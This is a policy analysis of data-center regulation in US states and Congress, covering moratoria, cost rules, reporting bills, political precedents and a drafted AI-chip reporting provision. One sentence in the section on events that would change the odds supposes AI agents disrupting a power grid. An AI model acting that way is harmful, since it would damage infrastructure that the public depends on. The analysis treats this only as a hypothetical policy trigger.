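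Texas legislators have more time and already have a bill. Senator Charles Perry filed SB 338 on November 12 with 15 joint authors, who together with him make up a majority of the Senate, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Hinojosa wants to pause new permits while the state settles its rules, but doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval. If the bill doesn't pass by the spring deadline, supporters could have to wait two years for the next regular session in 2029, unless the governor calls a special session.

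In New York, about 30 applications were pending when Hochul announced the pause. In a September Siena poll, 63% of voters said they wouldn't want a data center near their part of the state after the pause expires. Hochul will be under pressure to extend the pause if the permanent rules aren't ready, and she could do so simply by letting the state's study run late.

Capstone expects governors with presidential ambitions, such as JB Pritzker of Illinois, to tighten permits. Pritzker's office has already rejected a slimmed-down Illinois bill as out of line with his principles. Because the 2028 presidential campaign will start well before the election, a governor who wants to run on having regulated data centers will need a law or an order by late 2027.

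### Events that would change the odds

**Electricity prices** affect state cost rules more than anything else. WXXI News reports that the price of a kilowatt-hour rose by more than 6% over the past year and by 39% over five years. Another winter of increases would push more commissions to act and make a pause easier to defend. Falling prices would help the industry, but probably not enough to get existing cost rules repealed, because no politician gains by asking households to pay a data center's share. A major blackout that people blamed on data centers would have more effect than a gradual price rise and could bring emergency limits within weeks.

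**A fall in AI investment** would make siting rules less likely but could make cost rules more likely. Technology shares dropped steeply in the week of the midterms, though mainly over fears of regulation. If companies stopped proposing new campuses, towns and states would have less reason to pause them, and the estimate for a pause by law should fall to perhaps 60%. A slump would also leave some utilities with substations and power plants built for data centers that were later canceled. Households would then face the costs that cost rules are meant to keep off their bills, so support for those rules could grow even as construction shrank.

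**A court ruling** against Hochul's order would make pauses by executive order riskier. It wouldn't bind governors in other states, whose powers depend on their own states' constitutions and laws, but developers' lawyers would cite it there. The chance of a new pause by the end of 2027 might drop from 95% to 85%. Legislatures would face more pressure to pass moratoria themselves, so the chance of a pause by law could rise.

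**A serious AI incident** would raise the chances of the duty to report computing more than those of any other rule, and might double or triple them if the cause were a hidden training run. It would have less effect on the chances of rules on buildings unless it also caused physical damage. If AI agents disrupted a power grid, for instance, utility commissions and governors would have a reason to ask what the data centers in their state were running, a question they have so far mostly left to Washington.

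## What can advocates prepare before a chance to legislate comes?

In August 2025, Tucson, Arizona, adopted rules for large water users after residents protested against Project Blue, a secretive data center proposal linked to Amazon's cloud business. According to the AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), the outcry gave officials enough support to pass a draft ordinance. Organizers and officials often don't know what to demand when such a chance comes, and AI Now wrote the toolkit to help them.

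Kingdon found that a law that passes soon after a crisis has usually existed as a draft for some time. Several of the state sessions that could produce data center laws in 2027 will end by early summer, and a group that has only an idea and no draft bill by then will probably have to wait for the next session.

### What a ready proposal contains

A proposal is ready when a legislator could introduce it this week and defend it at a hearing. It needs a statement of the problem, supporting evidence, bill text, a legal basis, an agency to run it, a cost estimate, a sponsor in each party, a weaker fallback version, and answers to likely objections. Even bills before Congress often lack some of these.

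A data center reporting law is harder for an unwilling administration to stall if the law itself lists what operators must report. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) is Ed Markey's companion to H.R. 9183, the House bill on environmental reports. It leaves the EPA to work out exactly what operators must report and sets no deadline for that work, so an administration that disliked the bill could stall it by never finishing the requirements. Dick Durbin's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), lists the requirements in its text. Operators of data centers of 25 MW or more would have to report their monthly energy and water use, the source of the water, and a forecast for at least the next five years, starting within a year of the bill becoming law.

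Durbin's bill also includes a way to pay for the reporting program, while Markey's provides no funding. Under Durbin's bill, states would collect the reports and could charge operators fees. In states without a program, federal agencies would do the work and charge enough to pay for it, without waiting for Congress to appropriate money.

Vague terms can delay a law even after it passes. In comments on a proposed framework for governing advanced AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that several provisions depended on the term "severe risk", which the framework didn't define. The institute cited a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

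A statute is harder to undo than an executive order such as President Biden's on computing clusters, but it needs votes, so a sponsor in each party matters. The four cosponsors of Markey's bill are all Democrats, as are both sponsors of the House version. But Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

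Opponents are preparing too. In May, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, wrote a script for answering critics of data centers. The Chamber acknowledges that the critics' best arguments concern strain on the grid and higher bills, and it tells supporters always to lead with the promise that residents won't pay data centers' costs. Anyone proposing a cost rule can expect opponents to say at the first hearing that the industry already pays its own way. A good reply would be to ask that the promise be written into the legislation.

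### Three packages already on the table

AI Now's toolkit is the most detailed of the three packages. It lists local, state and federal measures and rates examples of existing or proposed policies from very strong to weak. For towns without data centers, its most important recommendation is a separate conditional use permit, which a town can revoke if the operator breaks the conditions. More than 40 organizations endorsed the local and state proposals. These organizations did not formally review the federal proposals, so a legislator shouldn't cite them as backers of AI Now's proposed national moratorium.

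The toolkit also offers weaker protections for places that can't adopt the strongest ones. But the AI Now Institute distrusts one popular compromise, the community benefits agreement, in which a developer promises a neighborhood money, jobs or other benefits. Its *Local Interventions* warns that such an agreement covers only one project and that a few residents can bargain away what others wanted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce tells its allies to emphasize these agreements when they talk to elected officials. The agreements may still suit some towns, but a group campaigning for a general rule should be careful about accepting one instead.

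The Chamber of Progress, a separate technology industry group whose corporate partners have included Google and Amazon, wants data centers built on predictable terms. The day after the midterms, it sent out a memo urging congressional Democrats to introduce three bills, which MeriTalk describes:

- The Pay Your Own Way Act would make campuses of 100 MW or more pay the full incremental cost of their electricity. FERC would write a model tariff, and states would have to adopt an equivalent to receive federal grid funding.
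- The Public Dollars, Public Benefits Act would offer faster federal permits and access to federal land to data centers that operate without public subsidies. It would also create public registers of financial incentives.
- The Closed Loop Act would set up state-level disclosure of water use by large industrial facilities, along with standards for how much they consume.

BAAJA, which became law a month later, covers much of the first bill. The funding condition would still give states a reason to write matching rules. Large technology companies could accept all three bills, since none would let a town refuse a data center and most of these companies have already promised to pay for their power. The memo is therefore useful to advocates as a record of the terms that part of the industry has accepted in advance. The group also wants the new Congress to set safety standards for AI itself, as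 Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

The third package comes from the Leadership Now Project (2026), a membership organization of centrist business leaders, and concerns AI models rather than buildings. According to Lau and colleagues, its November roadmap calls for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and rules on who is liable for harm. Most businesses buy AI rather than develop it, so the members would probably benefit from knowing who is liable when a model fails. They also want to keep using AI, and the organization's broader agenda, *Business Plan for America*, lists innovation as its first principle for workforce policy.

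| Test | AI Now | Chamber of Progress | Leadership Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Harm to residents, public budgets and the environment | Household bills, subsidies and water use | Dangerous AI models and unreported incidents |
| Form | Menu of measures with examples and some model clauses | Three bills in outline | Policy roadmap |
| Who would act | Towns, states and Congress | Congress, FERC and states | Congress |
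| Likely sponsors | Progressive Democrats, and local officials of either party | Democrats who want construction to continue | Centrists in both parties |
| Fallback | Weaker protections where a ban isn't feasible | Congress could pass any bill separately | Incident reporting could pass alone |
| Who gains most | Residents who don't want a data center | Technology companies that want to build, and utility customers | Businesses that use AI, and the public if the halt power works |

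None of the packages centers on counting the chips in American data centers. The AI Now Institute comes closest to combining the two subjects, since it wants governments to pass data center laws together with bans on harmful uses of AI. The Leadership Now roadmap would probably do the most about dangerous models, but the power it proposes to halt deployment would be the hardest to define and to get through Congress. Its supporters may have to settle for incident reporting, for which Moran's bill gives them a text and a Republican sponsor.

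### From an essay to an agency in three years

In the summer of 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, published the essay *Unsafe at Any Rate* in the journal *Democracy*. She pointed out that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a family could take out a mortgage that had a similar chance of putting them out of their home. A federal commission already oversaw the safety of toasters, and Warren proposed another for mortgages, credit cards and other loans.

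The essay described a problem and proposed an agency modeled on one Congress had created in 1972. It was not yet a bill, and few people in power were looking for one. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and in March 2009 Durbin and other Democrats introduced a Senate bill to create Warren's commission. That June, the Treasury Department included a version of the commission in its financial reform plan. On July 21, 2010, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

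The Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after Lehman's collapse, even though Warren had already proposed the new agency, and Congress changed her plan. It created a bureau with a single director instead of a commission, and put it inside the Federal Reserve, which also funds it. Most car dealers won an exemption. The act passed the Senate 60 to 39 with three Republican votes, so its sponsors had little room to refuse concessions.

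The statute has kept the bureau in existence, but in February 2025 an acting director appointed by President Trump told staff to stop most of their work. Even when a law requires an agency to collect reports, the agency's leaders may not want to read them.

### California's second attempt

California's SB 1047 is a closer precedent for AI rules. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the attorney general could have sued them if a model caused serious harm.

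SB 1047 would also have required anyone operating a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Biden's order, to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also asked several experts to help develop rules. Their report, published in June 2025, favored transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

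Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around similar ideas. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, despite Newsom's complaint about focusing on the largest models, but dropped the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits and the identity checks for customers of computing clusters. Wiener got a law quickly because he accepted a weaker version and because the governor's experts had supplied arguments for it. But the law was a defeat for anyone who mainly wanted a rule on computing. A group should decide in advance which parts of a bill it could give up without losing its reason for supporting it.

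### Proposals that failed while people were paying attention

Maine's legislature passed a moratorium bill while opposition to data centers was rising fast. Governor Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings. If that was her real reason, a one-sentence exemption could have saved the bill. Before sending it to her, its supporters needed to find out what she would sign and decide whether blocking that one data center was worth losing the moratorium.

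Better preparation doesn't always get a law passed. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school in December 2012, Democratic senator Joe Manchin and Republican senator Pat Toomey wrote a compromise amendment to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported such checks, but in April 2013 the amendment got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Its opponents included a well-organized minority that voted on the issue for years afterward. Advocates of AI rules should be cautious about polls that show broad support for regulation, because few of those supporters may care enough to vote against a senator who opposed it.

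### A worked example: reporting AI chips

The sponsors of H.R. 9183 will probably have to reintroduce it in January, which gives them an easy opportunity to revise it. For example, advocates could propose that the environmental reports the bill already requires also cover AI chips.

They would first have to explain why the government needs the information, which may be the weakest part of the proposal. No known disaster has happened because officials didn't know where America's large computing clusters were. Advocates would have to argue that, without knowing who has the chips, the government could not promptly find a dangerous training run or check whether companies were obeying a future limit on training. An inventory of chips would also help forecast how much electricity data centers will need. Brookings notes that estimates of data centers' effects vary greatly because researchers can't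 see companies' data.

The provision could look like this. The choices are the author's, but most of them adapt a rule or bill that already exists:

| Part | Draft provision | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of AI data centers above 50 MW; tenants must give the operator their figures | H.R. 9183, with tenants added |
| Which facts | Location, owners of the site and the chips, number of chips of each model, total computing capacity, and any other sites that work with this one as a single cluster | Biden's 2023 order, with more detail |
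| When | Once a year, and within 30 days if capacity has grown by more than a quarter since the last report | Between H.R. 9183's yearly reports and Commerce's 2024 proposal for quarterly ones |
| To whom | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | The 2024 proposal |
| Confidentiality | No release of figures for individual sites; national and regional totals published | The 2024 proposal and Durbin's bill |
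| Penalty | $400 per MW for each day a report is late | Durbin's fine, scaled to size |
| Cost | About $8 million a year, paid by fees on operators | Durbin's bill |
| Start | One year after enactment, even if Commerce has written no regulations | Durbin's bill |

The bill needs to account for tenants because the company that runs a data center often doesn't own the servers in it. The bill could define an AI chip by the same technical standard Commerce uses for export controls, which chipmakers already apply. Operators would not have to report what their customers run or hand over model weights or algorithms.

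A 50 MW data center can run about 25,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at about 2 kilowatts each with servers and cooling. At 16-bit precision, that is a little over half the computing capacity that triggered Biden's 2023 duty, so the new provision would cover more sites than his did. If the sponsors had to accept a 100 MW threshold to pass the bill, it would still cover a data center with 50,000 B200s, which is slightly above the old computing threshold.

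**Confidentiality.** H.R. 9183's approach wouldn't work for chips. It protects only trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Senate text leaves the EPA's duties under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) unchanged. Someone who requested a particular campus's chip count might get it if Commerce couldn't show that the number was commercially sensitive. FOIA has an exemption for information that another statute protects, but a new statute has to cite that exemption specifically, so the reporting provision should cite it. In the Federal Register (2024), Commerce promised to treat companies' answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, but that act's protection wouldn't cover a separate reporting law, which would need its own.

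**Penalty.** Durbin's bill would fine an operator $20,000 for each day it negligently failed to file a federal report. The total after six months would be $3.6 million, which could worry the owner of a small data center but not a company with a 1 GW campus. A daily fine of $400 per MW would still be $20,000 a day for a 50 MW site, but it would be $400,000 a day for the 1 GW campus, or $72 million after six months. The fine would start on the first day, unlike H.R. 9183's penalty.

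**Cost.** If the duty covered 500 sites, Commerce might need 25 people at $200,000 each and another $3 million for a secure database and inspections. These figures are assumptions, not official estimates. An equal fee on every site to cover the $8 million total would be $16,000. A 50 MW data center running at 80% of capacity and paying 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would spend about $35 million a year on electricity, so the fee would hardly affect its budget.

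Joining the two reports would also make false answers easier to catch. If an operator told Commerce that it had 5,000 B200s and told the EPA that it drew 48 MW, far more than those chips need, inspectors would have a reason to visit and check whether ordinary servers explained the difference.

### What opponents would say

Companies will reasonably object that a chip count is a trade secret, because a rival could use it to estimate the size of a developer's next model. Keeping the figures from the public would address that concern, but foreign spies might still steal them, and a complete list of America's largest clusters would be very useful to them. Commerce could store the list as it stores other sensitive security information, though no storage is perfectly safe. Advocates' best reply is that a large campus is already visible from the air and companies often announce its size, so a leak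 would reveal less than opponents suggest. If that doesn't satisfy Congress, operators could report a range, such as 20,000 to 50,000 chips, and keep exact counts for inspectors.

A second dispute would be over which agency receives the reports. The EPA has no particular reason to understand AI chips, and Republicans would be suspicious of giving it a role in AI. Commerce ran the mandatory survey of AI developers in 2024 and already knows the chips through export controls. Reports under Moran's bill would also go to Commerce, so at least some Republicans accept that choice. But the department was slow in the Megaspeed case, so the provision should require it to tell Congress each year how many reports it received, how many were late and what it did about them.

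The added duty could also put the rest of the bill at risk. Environmental groups that want data on water and pollution may not want to fight Nvidia and the AI developers as well. Two House committees already share the bill, and a duty for the bureau that runs export controls could bring in a third. Brookings reports that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, has called for a national moratorium. He is therefore unlikely to find a reporting duty too strict, but the chairs of other committees might.

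Advocates can reduce this risk by writing the chip duty as a separate section that the sponsors can remove without rewriting anything else. They should also talk to the environmental groups before approaching the sponsors. The two sides share an interest, since H.R. 9183 already calls for figures on electronic waste and computing performance per watt, both of which depend on the chips. If the section has to be removed, advocates could propose a much milder measure. The bill orders a one-year federal study that must consider hardware, and a short amendment could require the study to estimate how many AI chips the country has.

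Developers could try to avoid the duty by splitting a campus. H.R. 9183 counts facilities together if they are on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", but it doesn't define "otherwise connected". Suppose a company builds three 40 MW data centers ten miles apart and links them with fiber to train one model. A lawyer could argue that only a shared fence or power line makes sites connected. The chip provision should count sites together whenever one company controls them and their chips can work on the same training run.

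A fixed network speed would be a poor way to define that link. The 2023 order counted machines joined at more than 100 gigabits per second, and less than a year later Commerce proposed 300, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). So Commerce should be able to update the technical test by regulation. A company could still avoid the duty by building unconnected 49 MW sites, but it would have a harder time using them as one cluster, and that use is what the government most wants to know about.

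### Attaching AI rules to energy bills

A chip duty could also be attached to a bill unrelated to environmental reports. Energy bills are attractive because both parties want to vote for lower electricity costs, and BAAJA showed that a cost rule can pass as part of a larger deal. Sen. Durbin's office has drafted a version of his reporting duty as an amendment, so he doesn't depend on his own bill getting a vote.

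However, negotiators often trade away attachments first. In 2025, the Senate removed a ten-year block on state AI rules from a budget bill that the House had passed. The Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that the block would also have stopped local limits on AI data centers. House members who had voted for the bill still had that vote on their record, and their opponents could use it against them in 2026. The same risk may make a legislator hesitate to accept an unfamiliar AI clause in an energy bill.

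Advocates would also lose allies if they attached their proposals to some energy bills. More than 200 organizations asked a House committee to reject a package that would speed up data center construction, according to Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress*. They included Greenpeace and the Center for Biological Diversity, which both endorsed AI Now's state and local proposals. Attaching a chip duty to that package might have gained the duty Republican votes but turned these groups against it.

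Procedural rules also limit which bills can carry a proposal. In the House, an amendment normally has to deal with the same subject as the bill, so the chair could rule out an amendment requiring a chip count if the bill is about electricity rates. The Senate is more permissive. Many state constitutions, including New Mexico's, allow only one subject in each bill.

The duties best suited to being attached to a bill are those that use the same facts as the bill itself. Chip reporting fits a bill on data center reporting because the operator, the threshold and the inspectors can be the same. A requirement to test AI models before release should be a separate bill, because it doesn't share those facts and would give everyone who opposes AI regulation a reason to oppose the energy provisions. In either kind of bill, advocates should include a clause preserving stricter state and local rules from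 the start. If they leave it until the final negotiations, the industry may ask for preemption in return for its support. The AI Now Institute has model language for this clause.

### Supporters who arrive late

A proposed data center moratorium in New Mexico has gained support, but some of its original sponsors worry that the new supporters will weaken it. State representative Nathan Small was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI, and helped negotiate a 2025 provision that cleared the way for it. He now supports a moratorium, according to KRWG, and says he changed his position after hearing constituents' concerns about electricity prices and water. Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed a moratorium in July, accuses House leaders who brought in Project Jupiter of "co-opting those efforts to dilute them." Angelica Rubio, another original sponsor,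 thinks the bill could be diluted but hopes the new supporters are sincere.

Lara Cadena's worry is reasonable, but her side needs people like Small. He chairs the House Appropriations and Finance Committee, and a bill will not pass with only its first supporters. Late supporters also bring in colleagues who would never have followed the original sponsors. Senator Crystal Brantley, a Republican, said that what she had heard of the planned data center rules sounded like a starting point she could agree with, although the Democrat drafting them hadn't yet contacted any Republicans.

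The original sponsors can protect the bill by deciding and publicly stating what it must contain before they negotiate. Lara Cadena has already named two conditions for any bill on permanent rules. It must bar data centers from using industrial revenue bonds, which lower their taxes, and make their private power systems meet the state's clean energy deadlines. Those conditions are specific enough to show whether a new supporter shares her goals or only supports a moratorium in name. If Small accepts the bond ban, his past support for Project Jupiter matters much less. If he wants to remove it, the sponsors will know what they would have to give up for his vote and can decide whether the remaining bill is worth passing.
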